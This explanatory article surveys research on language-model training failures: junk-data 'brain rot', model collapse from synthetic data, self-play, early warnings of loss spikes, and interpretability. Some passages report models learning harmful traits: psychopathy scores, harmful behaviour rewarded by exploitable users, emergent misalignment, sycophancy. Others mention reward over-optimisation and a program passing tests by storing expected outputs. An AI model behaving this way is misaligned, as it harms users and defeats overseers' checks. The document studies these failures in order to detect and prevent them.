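Xing and colleagues summarised their results using Hedges' $g$, which expresses the difference between the two groups in standard deviations of the scores within them. They report values above 0.3 for reasoning, long texts and safety. Because the models' scores were already far apart, $g$ could stay small even if every model got worse. Four models are also too few to estimate $g$ precisely.

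The claim that junk posts give models "dark traits" depends even more on one model. On a multiple-choice personality test, Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after training on the control posts and 75.7 after training on the junk posts. Qwen2.5 7B's scores were 0.5, 0.3 and 1.1.

After training on junk posts, Llama 3 8B gave most of its wrong answers without any reasoning. This may be partly because it had just been trained on many very short texts, but length wasn't the whole explanation. When Xing and colleagues selected junk posts only by popularity, Llama's science score was 16.6 points lower than with the control posts. When they selected only by length, it was 10 points lower. The model had no access to a post's popularity, so popular posts must have differed in some other way. The junk posts were angrier and more negative than the controls, but the researchers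 did not establish that this caused the decline.

Some of the damage came from the extra training itself. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the same amount of ordinary web text, its science score fell from 77.2 to 66.6, more than half as far as it fell after junk. The results also depended on the learning rate. At ten times the original rate, the long-text score fell to 11.6 after junk and to 40.3 after the control posts. At a tenth of the original rate, the scores were 87.6 and 91.9, a gap of about 4 points compared with about 19 at the original rate, but the model also learned less from the posts. A 70-billion-parameter model's score on the harder science questions fell by about 5 points, but that test had no control posts for comparison.

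The experiment doesn't show that human text is inherently harmful. Both sets of posts came from Twitter, and the researchers did not test whether machine-written posts of the same length and style would cause the same damage. Their definition of junk also leaves out many of the problems that concern developers in web text, including random noise and planted documents, which can cause other kinds of failure.

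### How much of the damage can developers undo?

A failure caused by text in the model's context is the easiest to fix, because the developer can remove that text. If the weights have changed, restoring an earlier version undoes the damage but also loses anything useful the model has learned since. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o because it still had the previous version. When a model learns continuously, a rollback loses more the longer the problem goes unnoticed.

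Further training could in principle repair a damaged model while keeping the useful changes, but it did not work well in the "brain rot" experiment. Xing and colleagues trained the damaged Llama model on 50,000 examples of following instructions, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk posts. The model still scored 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below on long texts. Extra training on clean web text helped less. The researchers deliberately used general material, so examples aimed at the missing skill might have worked better.

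In another approach, a stronger model criticised Llama's reasoning and asked it to try again. After six rounds, Llama skipped its reasoning about as rarely as the original model did. When the damaged model criticised its own reasoning instead, its answers got worse. The weights did not change in either case, so at least some of the lost performance could be recovered with the right context, though the stronger model also supplied some of the reasoning.

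Mixing in better text from the start was sometimes more effective. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted the posts by quality. Training only on the low-quality posts lowered Llama's science score to 67.7. When 20% of the text came from better posts, the score was 77.6, about the same as the original score. With the short, popular posts, using 20% better text raised the score only from 57.2 to 64.1, and an equal mixture raised it to 69.3.

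Adding good data may help less when the reward is the problem. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety data, but the exploitable users still rewarded harmful behaviour, so each new round of feedback could teach it again.

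## Does a system that trains on its own output need human data?

Research on model collapse suggests that human data may keep some systems stable, because errors can otherwise build up over generations of models. But developers can also limit these errors by keeping old data, adding new data or checking the model's output, none of which has to involve human writing.

### Copying a copy

The effect appears even in a bell curve. Suppose a computer fits a curve to 100 numbers, draws 100 new numbers from it, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual maximum-likelihood fit sets the variance, a measure of spread, to the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. Numbers lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is 1% too low on average. The expected variance after $t$ generations is

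$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^t \sigma_0^2$$

which is about 37% of the original after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Most runs do worse than this, because a few runs in which the variance happens to grow pull the average up. In the median run, only about 13% of the variance is left after 100 generations.

Correcting the estimate so that it is right on average in every generation doesn't prevent the collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance still shrinks to zero. To see why, suppose the variance is equally likely to rise by half or fall by half at each step. Its average never changes, but one rise and one fall together leave only 75% of it, so it shrinks in nearly every long run. Larger samples slow this down. With 10,000 numbers instead of 100, and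 without the correction, the expected variance takes about 10,000 generations to fall to 37% of its starting value.

Rare words can disappear in the same way. A word that makes up one in a thousand words of a text has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000. If the next model learns only the frequencies in that sample, it gives the word a probability of zero, and no later model can bring it back. A real language model's softmax gives every word a probability above zero, so rare words should be less likely to disappear permanently. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output has little resemblance to the original data and usually much less variety.

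### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. The model then generated a 64-token continuation of each 64-token block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to produce another, and continued the process for nine generations.

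The experiment measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 34 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained on none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. These later models were clearly worse, but they still predicted Wikipedia text far better than the model did before any fine-tuning.

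In a second version of the experiment, each generation of models also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance fell only slightly. This is encouraging, but these models also went through their training data ten times instead of five, so the retained text may not explain the whole difference.

Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which probably made the decline steeper. Beam search looks for the most probable continuations, so the artificial text left out unusual wording before the next model started training.

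### What if developers keep the old data?

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that new text usually joins old text on the web and does not replace it. They analyse linear regression, where a model learns from $T$ examples with $d$ inputs each and then produces labels for the next model, with fresh noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If each dataset replaces the last one, the error after $n$ generations is

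$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the datasets accumulate, it is

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Since $\pi^2/6$ is about 1.64, the error never rises more than 64% above that of the first model. When generation $i$ trains, the newest batch makes up $1/i$ of the data, so its noise has $1/i$ of its usual effect on the fit and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error.

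The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's. In the third column, the dataset grows as fast as it does with accumulation but contains only the latest model's output.

| Generation | Replace the data | Replace with ever more data | Accumulate the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data slows the growth of the error but doesn't stop it, so keeping the old data helps beyond increasing the amount of data. The calculation adds no new outside data, and by the hundredth generation the original data makes up only 1% of the total.

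Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in language models with 9 to 125 million parameters trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. With replacement, the loss on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next, and rose faster when the models sampled words less randomly. With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell.

However, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the "real" data in this experiment. The developers prevented collapse by keeping the data the models were supposed to imitate, and that data did not need to be written by humans.

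Accumulation also has limits. In an experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly. The models kept broad differences such as gender but seemed to stop producing details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone, because so much of the accumulated data is synthetic.

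A growing store of text may not preserve variety either. In *LLM Web Dynamics*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) had three language models comment on the future of Bitcoin for 60 rounds. In each round, every model first read a random half of a shared collection, which started with 20 posts about cryptocurrencies and gained three machine-written posts per round. By the end, about 90% of the posts were machine-written and the three models gave almost identical answers. The models' weights never changed, so the convergence happened entirely through the context. Part of it may come from the larger samples, since each model read 10 posts at the start and about 100 at the end, and larger samples differ less by chance.

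### Can 1% of synthetic data cause collapse?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, report that even 1% of synthetic data can lead to collapse. This sounds alarming, but they use the word for something much milder than gibberish. In their simplest regression model, the extra error from synthetic data approaches

$$\text{extra error} \approx p^2 D$$

as the dataset grows, where $p$ is the synthetic share and $D$ measures how far the synthetic data differs from the real data. If $p$ is 1%, the extra error is one ten-thousandth of what it would be with synthetic data alone. It is a floor that more data can't lower as long as the synthetic share stays the same. That could matter to a developer who relies on ever larger datasets, but the model doesn't break down.

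The floor exists because the analysis assumes that the synthetic data has a consistent error, which adding more of it doesn't reduce. Better synthetic data makes $D$ smaller. Dohmatob and colleagues also find that larger models generally degrade more when the mismatch is large, but that this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples. Current language models train on far more tokens than they have parameters, so the first result may be more relevant to them, though a simplified regression model is weak evidence of how they behave.

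Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. Some require the error to grow without limit, while others count any increase, so researchers can disagree about whether the same result is collapse. In one experiment, a face generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Its developers called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues did not, because the error had stopped growing.

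Schaeffer and colleagues also reinterpret the bell-curve theorem, in which Shumailov and colleagues proved that the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts away, and that the vanishing variance is a separate effect. They also note that in an earlier version of the OPT-125M experiment, performance worsened at first and then levelled off, with perplexity 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model.

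They conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly depend on developers throwing away all their old data, and that losing rare material is a more realistic danger. This seems a fair reading of the experiments. An average score could hide such a loss, since rare material contributes little to the average.

### Trillions of machine-written tokens

Pretraining at full scale gives some reason to doubt that synthetic text is harmful in itself. *K2-Horizon* was pretrained on roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which made up far more than 1% of its pretraining text. The K2 Team reports that its flagship came first or second on most agentic and coding tests against four other open models. This would be hard to explain if a modest amount of synthetic text ruined language models. The flagship might still have been slightly better with different text, so the result can't rule out a small error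 floor.

The K2 Team filtered its synthetic text, and the full training mixture still relied heavily on the web, so the flagship did not learn from machine text alone. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. In a wide range of cases, a model collapses only if its training data traces back, directly or through other models, to a model with no stable source. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if whatever generated the text had a stable source.

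The kind of synthetic text matters too. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) finds that most of the benefits come from text that a model has rephrased, while newly generated textbook-style text often makes performance worse, even when most of the training data is natural. Perhaps rephrasing works better because it keeps the content of the source document, whereas a generated textbook contains only information already in the generating model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the safe share of synthetic data in a repeated loop depends on the task.

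### Is one real data point enough?

*Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), the preprint of a result published in *Physical Review Letters* in May 2026, shows that adding at least one outside data point in every round of retraining could prevent collapse, so one point at the beginning would not be enough. The point represents the real distribution, and the mathematics does not require a person to have made it, although Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* reported that a single human-made data point could prevent collapse.

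They study exponential families, a class of fairly simple probability distributions that includes bell curves and coin flips. For example, a model learns that a coin has landed heads 60% of the time, simulates 50 flips, learns the new frequency from those, and repeats. The frequency wanders until a round contains only heads or only tails, after which it can never change. There is a 60% chance that the model ends up always predicting heads and a 40% chance that it ends up always predicting tails.

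Adding one real flip to every round prevents the model from getting stuck forever, but its estimates can still be inaccurate. Jangjoo and colleagues derive a formula for the model's long-run behavior. For a fair coin with one real flip per round and large simulated samples, the formula makes every estimate between 0% and 100% heads equally likely, so the model is useless as a guide to the coin. With 100 real flips per round, the estimate is typically off by about 3.5 percentage points, however many simulated flips there are.

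Outside data isn't always necessary. In one of the models Jangjoo and colleagues analysed, a penalty on large parameter values prevented collapse without it. In another, a similar restriction failed and outside data worked. They acknowledge that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analyse, so it would be premature to assume that adding one outside data point per round would prevent collapse in language models. The problem may also be less urgent than headlines make it seem, since model collapse has not yet happened in a deployed system, according to Live Science.

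### What if nothing comes from outside?

Zenil (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* that a model which relies more and more on its own output must degenerate. He writes $\alpha$ for the share of fresh outside data in each generation. If $\alpha$ stays above zero and the model can represent its training data perfectly, the model approaches the true distribution. With an $\alpha$ of 10%, about 12% of the original gap remains after 20 generations. As $\alpha$ falls towards zero, the correction from outside data disappears and small random errors accumulate.

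Whether such a system needs human data depends on how the training loop works. Zenil assumes that all the synthetic data comes from the current model and that nobody selects the better outputs. In the calculation by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the share of original data also falls towards zero, but the error stays bounded because the older data stays in the training set. Zenil claims that collapse is inevitable, but the argument supports a narrower conclusion.

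Zenil also argues that a model can't gain information about the world by training on its own output. This is right in the technical sense of "information", but a system can become more capable without new information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes an enormous amount of computation. Zenil partly accepts this, since he distinguishes between predicting what a program will do and running it. He also exempts systems whose answers can be checked by a formal, executable environment, such as a game with fixed rules.

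### What an outside check adds

Checking a model's outputs changes the training loop because the check determines which outputs the next model learns from. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, makes one common mistake 20% of the time and makes other mistakes the rest of the time. The next model gives each answer as often as it appears among the answers that pass the check.

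| Check | Correct | Common mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Accepts a random fifth of wrong answers | 68% | 9% | 23% |
| Always accepts the common mistake | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Without a check, accuracy stays at 30% on average, and in the long run chance decides which answer survives. The check that makes random errors raises accuracy to 68% after one round and to 91% after two. This suggests that self-improvement through a check doesn't require a perfect one, contrary to what Zenil writes. With the check that has a consistent blind spot, accuracy stalls at 60%, because that check can't tell the correct answer from the common mistake. A reward model with a blind spot can lead to reward over-optimisation in the same way.

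The rules of a game come close to a perfect check, because they settle who won. A proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, is nearly as reliable. But it doesn't check whether the theorem expresses what the mathematician meant, or whether anyone would care about it. A test suite runs a program on selected inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It misses errors that occur only on other inputs, and a program could pass by storing the expected results.

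People design games and write most tests, so human knowledge still enters the system, but as rules that don't need to grow with the training data. The model can produce millions of examples under the same rules.

### Self-play with and without human games

In self-play, a system learns by competing against itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go this way, starting from random moves and using no human games, and it became stronger than the earlier versions of AlphaGo that had learned from them. It is the clearest example of a system that trains on its own output without needing human data. The rules determined the result of every game, so the program could learn which of its moves tended to win.

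DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which played the strategy game StarCraft II, relied much more on human games. It began by imitating recorded matches, and its developers kept steering it towards human strategies during later training. Human games gave it a useful starting point, because StarCraft offers so many possible actions that a program acting at random would rarely discover a good strategy. The difference was not due to the lack of a reliable check, since StarCraft also has a clear winner.

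Self-play can also fail to improve a player, even with perfect rules. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who learns only to beat their latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but the player never gets better. AlphaStar's developers reduced this problem by training against a league of opponents that included earlier versions of its agents, much as keeping old data helps a language model.

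### Language models that write their own problems

Several methods from 2025 apply self-play to language models. In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems and tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers, so the method works only for problems whose answers can be checked by running code.

R-Zero has no external check on its answers. One copy of a model writes questions, another answers each of them several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. This works when the wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 20% of the time, the right answer usually wins the vote. But if it gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, that answer usually wins. The R-Zero paper reports that the voted answers became less accurate over successive rounds as the questions got harder, which is expected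 when a model checks its own answers.

Other forms of self-improvement also stop producing gains. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models that revised their own text usually stopped improving after a few rounds. The models often failed to correct a mistake even when shown where it was. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a system that selects its own training data can select badly, and that these errors reduce variety and performance over time.

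In SPICE, one copy of the model reads a document and writes a question whose answer is in the text, and another copy has to answer without seeing the document. The document provides new material and a way to check the answer. Its developers reported better results with documents than without them, which suggests that outside text helps when there is no formal check. The method needs accurate and varied documents, which don't have to be written by humans, although most text with those qualities still is.

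All three methods also started from models that had already learned language from human text, so these experiments can't show how well a language model would learn without any. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner, but a language model that started with random tokens would almost never write a program that runs or a question worth answering.

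## Can a coming collapse be seen inside the network?

Engineers noticed most of the failures described so far through the loss, the reward or user complaints, usually after the damage had started. They can also take measurements inside the network, either to warn of a failure or to explain it. A warning sign only has to change before the failure happens, and it can be useful even if nobody knows why it changes. An explanation has to identify what the network was computing and how that led to the failure, and it often comes too late to save the run.

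### Ten steps of warning

The internal measurement that needs the least extra computation is the size of the gradient, which training software already computes. *K2-Horizon* tests whether gradient size predicts the spontaneous loss spikes in the flagship's pretraining. It estimates the chance that a spike begins at each step from the size of the gradient over the preceding steps, accounting for how recently the run had spiked or restarted and how often it had been spiking.

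Gradient size clearly predicted a spike only in the last ten steps before it. When the logarithm of the gradient's size rose by one standard deviation over those steps, the odds of a spike rose to 1.9 times their usual value in phase 1 and 1.8 times in phase 2. Gradients from 11 to 100 steps before a spike did not measurably improve the prediction.

Even this signal would be hard to use. Phase 1 had 83 spike episodes in the 210,000 steps that the team kept, about one every 2,500 steps. A rise of three standard deviations multiplies the odds of a spike by about seven, but only to roughly one in 370 per step. An engineer who stopped the run at every such rise would usually do so needlessly. The team does not treat the rise as an independent warning, because it comes so late that it may already be part of the spike.

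### Signs that appear thousands of steps earlier

Other researchers report much longer warnings. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Alignment as Predictor of Loss Explosion in Neural Network Training*, start from the fact that a weight matrix stretches its input more in some directions than in others. They compare each input vector $h$ with the direction $u$ that the matrix stretches most:

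$$\text{SA} = \frac{h\cdot u}{\|h\|\,\|u\|}$$

The alignment lies between −1 and 1. If a matrix triples the first component of its input and leaves the second unchanged, $u$ is (1, 0). The input (1, 2) then has an alignment of 0.45, and (−1, 2) has −0.45. In a healthy layer, some inputs have positive alignment and others negative, and the average is near zero. Qiu and colleagues argue that if nearly all inputs have alignments of the same sign, each update strengthens the same direction, which makes the weights grow and then the activations (the numbers that the network's units output). They derive this for a simple network without attention.

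They tested the measure on two models that failed in training. The first was a 12-layer GPT-2 model whose loss explodes around step 11,000 when it trains in BF16 with FlashAttention, a fast program for computing attention. The average alignment in one layer fell below −0.2 by step 6,671, whereas the size of that layer's weights did not look abnormal until about step 8,000. The second was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which failed at step 647 when its learning rate was five times that of a stable run. Its average alignment had reached about −0.2 by step 76. In the stable runs, the average stayed close to zero.

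The usual measurements were worse at predicting collapse. As the GPT-2 model approached failure, the gradient in the affected layer shrank from 0.08 to 0.01, which would usually suggest that training was stable. A maximum activation of 20 was normal in the GPT-2 model but preceded failure in the Qwen model, so no single threshold would have worked for both.

However, Qiu and colleagues looked at layers they had already identified as the source of the trouble, using the size of the weights. In a new run, an engineer would have to watch many layers and would see some drift by chance. The researchers do not report how often the measure gives a false alarm, and two failures are too few to estimate how many it would miss.

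In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a fault while training a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active. They cut digits from the numbers that FlashAttention uses to compute gradients. Small errors like these matter if they point in the same direction, because over 10,000 steps they add up to 10,000 times the size of one error, compared with about 100 times for random errors.

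Consistent errors should also concentrate the weight updates in a few directions. Huang and colleagues therefore measured the effective rank of the change in the attention weights over the last 500 steps, using the squared strength of each direction. At step 15,000, the run with the most severe fault had 87% of the healthy run's effective rank. A cruder measure, which depends mainly on the strongest direction, was down to 51%. The same two measures of the weights themselves were still at 97% and 96%, because earlier learning hid the recent change. The loss was still falling and test accuracy was still improving at that point, and the loss didn't start rising until about 4,000 steps later, near step 19,000.

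A milder fault raised the loss at about step 36,000. Here the clearest sign was in the changes to the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the attention logits. At step 35,000 the spread of these changes was 26% below the healthy run's, compared with 17% for the two matrices taken separately. With the mildest fault it was 10% below, but Huang and colleagues mark no upturn in the loss for that run. Either that run was going to fail later or the measure had picked up a harmless change.

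| Measurement | Failure | Warning | Origin of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient size (*K2-Horizon*) | Loss spikes in a 375-billion-parameter model | Ten steps at most | Spontaneous |
| Spectral alignment (Qiu and colleagues) | Loss explosion in a small GPT-2 model | About 4,300 steps | Known fault, reproduced |
| Spectral alignment (Qiu and colleagues) | Loss explosion in a half-billion-parameter model | About 570 steps | Learning rate set too high |
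| Spread of weight updates (Huang and colleagues) | Rising loss in an 8-billion-parameter model | About 4,000 steps | Injected rounding errors |

The long warnings all come from failures that the researchers set up or knew about in advance. Spontaneous spikes may also have earlier signs, since the K2 Team tested only the size of the gradient. But these spikes may be a different kind of failure. Errors that build up over thousands of steps leave time for a warning, while a sudden spike may not. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* lists three possible causes of spikes in large runs: catapults, crossings of the stability boundary, and escapes from a low region of the loss. A measure designed for one of them could easily miss the others, just as the attention-logit thresholds for noisy data would miss a problem in the output layer.

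The measure used by Huang and colleagues also needs a healthy run for comparison, because healthy updates can be concentrated in a few directions too. Nobody trains a second copy of a frontier model just for this comparison. The rounding error that Chen and colleagues tracked before their time-bomb spikes can be measured without a second run. They recomputed the output logits in 32-bit precision from the same final vectors and compared them with the BF16 logits. But this measure covers only rounding in the output layer, and those failures were also induced.

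### Detecting a failure is not the same as warning of it

A better way to test a warning sign is to set a limit on false alarms in advance and then check when the alarm goes off. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) did this for repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. These loops are failures in a finished model's output rather than in training, but they arose spontaneously.

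De Negri and colleagues collected 10 answers to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models and marked the token at which each loop began. Their alarm was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of one layer's activations at every token and goes off if the sum exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that about 5% of healthy answers would trigger a false alarm. The table shows how often the first alarm came before the loop, counting only looping answers that triggered an alarm.

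| Model | Probe warned before the loop | Random alarms | Median timing of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The probe gave advance warning of most loops in two models, but mostly detected them afterwards in the third. A conventional score for telling looping answers from healthy ones did not show this difference, because it was above 0.99 out of 1 for all three. A rule that only checked whether the answer had reached the length limit scored just as well, although it could never give advance warning.

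The warnings were also less useful than they appear from the percentages. Llama looped in 284 of roughly 3,650 test answers, so the probe gave about 170 early warnings and about 180 false alarms. It warned of only 20% of Llama's loops in time on types of prompts it had not been trained on. The probe may also be partly detecting answer length, since loops in Apertus and Llama usually started after a healthy answer would have ended. None of the warning signs for training failures has been tested comparably, and they might look much weaker if they were.

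### Why a network is hard to read

A probe can predict a loop without showing what the model is computing when the loop starts. Researchers would have to interpret the network's representations to explain that, and three properties make this difficult.

One is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that small networks do this when each feature is rarely present. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent three features. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

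$$A=(1,\,0)\qquad B=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad C=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

If only A is present, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative values gives the right answer. If A and B are both present, their dot products are only 0.5 each, and if all three features are present, they cancel out. The arrangement works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But the first unit responds to all three, so a researcher can't tell from that unit alone which feature is present.

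Another obstacle is that a few activations can be enormous. Sun and colleagues found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) that these values stay nearly the same whatever the input, and that the model works badly if they are set to zero. A researcher studying the largest activations may therefore find something closer to a built-in constant than a response to the input. Large activations are also a poor warning sign of collapse, because a stable model can have them.

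The third obstacle is that some parts of a network have hardly been trained. Developers may build the vocabulary from one collection of text and train the model on another, so a token in the vocabulary may almost never appear in the training text. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", which came from a Reddit username. Rumbelow and Watkins reported in 2023 that GPT-3 models often could not repeat it and gave unrelated words instead. This problem can be detected from the weights. Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) finds such tokens largely by looking for vectors that resemble those of tokens known to be unused. More human text containing the token would probably fix the fault.

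### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular tool for undoing superposition is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of numbers $f$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from the list:

$$f=\max(0,\;W_e x+b_e)\qquad \hat x = W_d f+b_d\qquad \text{loss}=\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

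The first part of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, the second penalizes using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. In the example with two units, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions A, B and C, and the active feature would show which was present. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

Many of the resulting features are easy to recognise, but they have often been disappointing in practice. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that simple linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data. The team said it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Kantamneni and colleagues tested autoencoders in situations where they ought to help, such as when data is scarce or mislabelled, and found no consistent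 advantage over ordinary methods (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025).

The features may still be meaningful despite these results. A probe can use whatever predicts the label, while an autoencoder is trained without labels and has to reconstruct all of the network's activations. An autoencoder is therefore more useful for finding something nobody thought to look for, but a probe is usually the better choice for a known failure with labelled examples.

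### Two networks that draw the same picture

Even a perfect description of a network's output can reveal little about its internal organisation. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, using images from Picbreeder, a website where visitors picked the images they liked and the software bred new variations from them, with no target. Each image came from a small network that takes the position of a point and returns its colour.

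Kumar and colleagues took several evolved networks, including one that draws a skull, and used gradient descent to train networks of the same design to draw the same images. The outputs were nearly identical, but the networks were very different inside. In the evolved skull network, changing a single weight could open and close the mouth while leaving the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the image in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because it splits up things that belong together, and entangled because it mixes things that don't.

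The researchers suspect that such representations make it harder for large models to generalise and to keep learning, but the experiment doesn't test this. The networks are tiny, each one draws a single picture, and the researchers looked at only a few pictures, which visitors had singled out as interesting. A language model learns from trillions of varied tokens, which may force it to reuse what it learns. Gradient descent also may not be the reason for the difference between the networks, because the evolved network reached the skull through many other images, while the trained network was aimed at the final image from the start.

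The result is mildly reassuring about learning from human data. The evolved networks were better organised, and people's choices had guided their evolution in one of the few truly open-ended systems that the public has used.

### Traits that show in the activations

Interpretability has had more success with changes in behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad material that causes emergent misalignment. Some features had become more active, and the most important was one that normally responds to text about morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better, so the feature helps cause the misbehaviour. The paper suggests that developers could monitor such features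 during training as an early warning.

*Persona Vectors* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, also tries prevention. The researchers compared answers that show a trait, such as sycophancy, with answers that don't, and found a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the trait. Fine-tuning models on material that encouraged a trait shifted their activations along the matching direction. Adding that direction to the activations during training reduced the shift, apparently because the model no longer had to learn it. This is the clearest case of interpretability preventing a failure, but the researchers chose both the trait and the harmful material.

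Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) study verbalizable representations, which are internal states that a model can put into words. If models could report these states reliably, it would be much easier to look for unwanted traits. Such reports would probably help less with a diverging run, since there is no obvious reason a model should be able to describe a rounding error in its own attention layers.

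### Has anyone diagnosed a collapse from the inside?

Researchers have fully explained at least one collapse. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) investigated the GPT-2 explosion that Qiu and colleagues had used to test spectral alignment. Users had been reporting it for more than two years without an explanation. Qiu and Yao trained the model on the same batches in the same order in each run and changed one part of the computation at a time.

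They traced the failure to the second layer. Using FlashAttention only there caused the failure, and replacing it only there prevented it. Computing the output of six of that layer's twelve attention heads in 32-bit precision also prevented the failure. They used spectral alignment to identify which versions were going to fail much sooner than if they had waited for each explosion. A warning sign can therefore be useful in the laboratory even if it isn't yet reliable enough for a large run.

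The cause was a small bias in rounding. Before applying the exponential in the softmax, the software subtracts the largest score, so the position with that score gets an attention weight of exactly $e^0=1$ before normalisation. If two positions tie for the largest score, both get a weight of 1, and the software adds their values at full size. In the affected heads these values were mostly negative, and BF16 tended to round their sum further down. In one example, a sum of about −4.704 became −4.719. A single error of this kind is harmless, but these errors kept the same sign and changed the model's weights in a similar way at different tokens and training steps, so they accumulated until the weights grew out of control.

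Qiu and Yao confirmed this with a very small change that would make no difference in exact arithmetic. When scores tie for the largest, their version subtracts a different number so that no weight is exactly 1. With this change, the small GPT-2 model trained for 600,000 steps without exploding, and a larger version trained for 100,000.

The diagnosis is convincing because Qiu and Yao tested nearly every link in the causal chain by changing it. The stable and failing runs trained on the same batches, so the text alone was not enough to cause the failure. Similarities among the network's representations let the errors add up, and Qiu and Yao could measure those similarities without knowing what the representations meant. Their method depended on a small model that failed in the same way every time, and they don't claim that other explosions have the same cause.

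This kind of investigation is rarely possible in large runs, but internal measurements can still narrow down where to look. When Huang and colleagues injected their attention fault, the measure based on queries and keys was about 13% lower than in the healthy run at step 15,000, while the entropy of the router's choices had changed by less than 0.6%. An engineer who saw this would look for the fault in attention rather than in the experts.

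Similarity between the router's weights for different experts is an unreliable sign that the experts are becoming redundant, although some developers monitor it for that purpose. In Huang and colleagues' survey of open models, this similarity was about 0 in GPT-OSS-120B and 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet the two models' routers spread their probability over the experts equally widely. Adding the same vector to the router's weights for every expert raises the similarity without changing any routing decisions.

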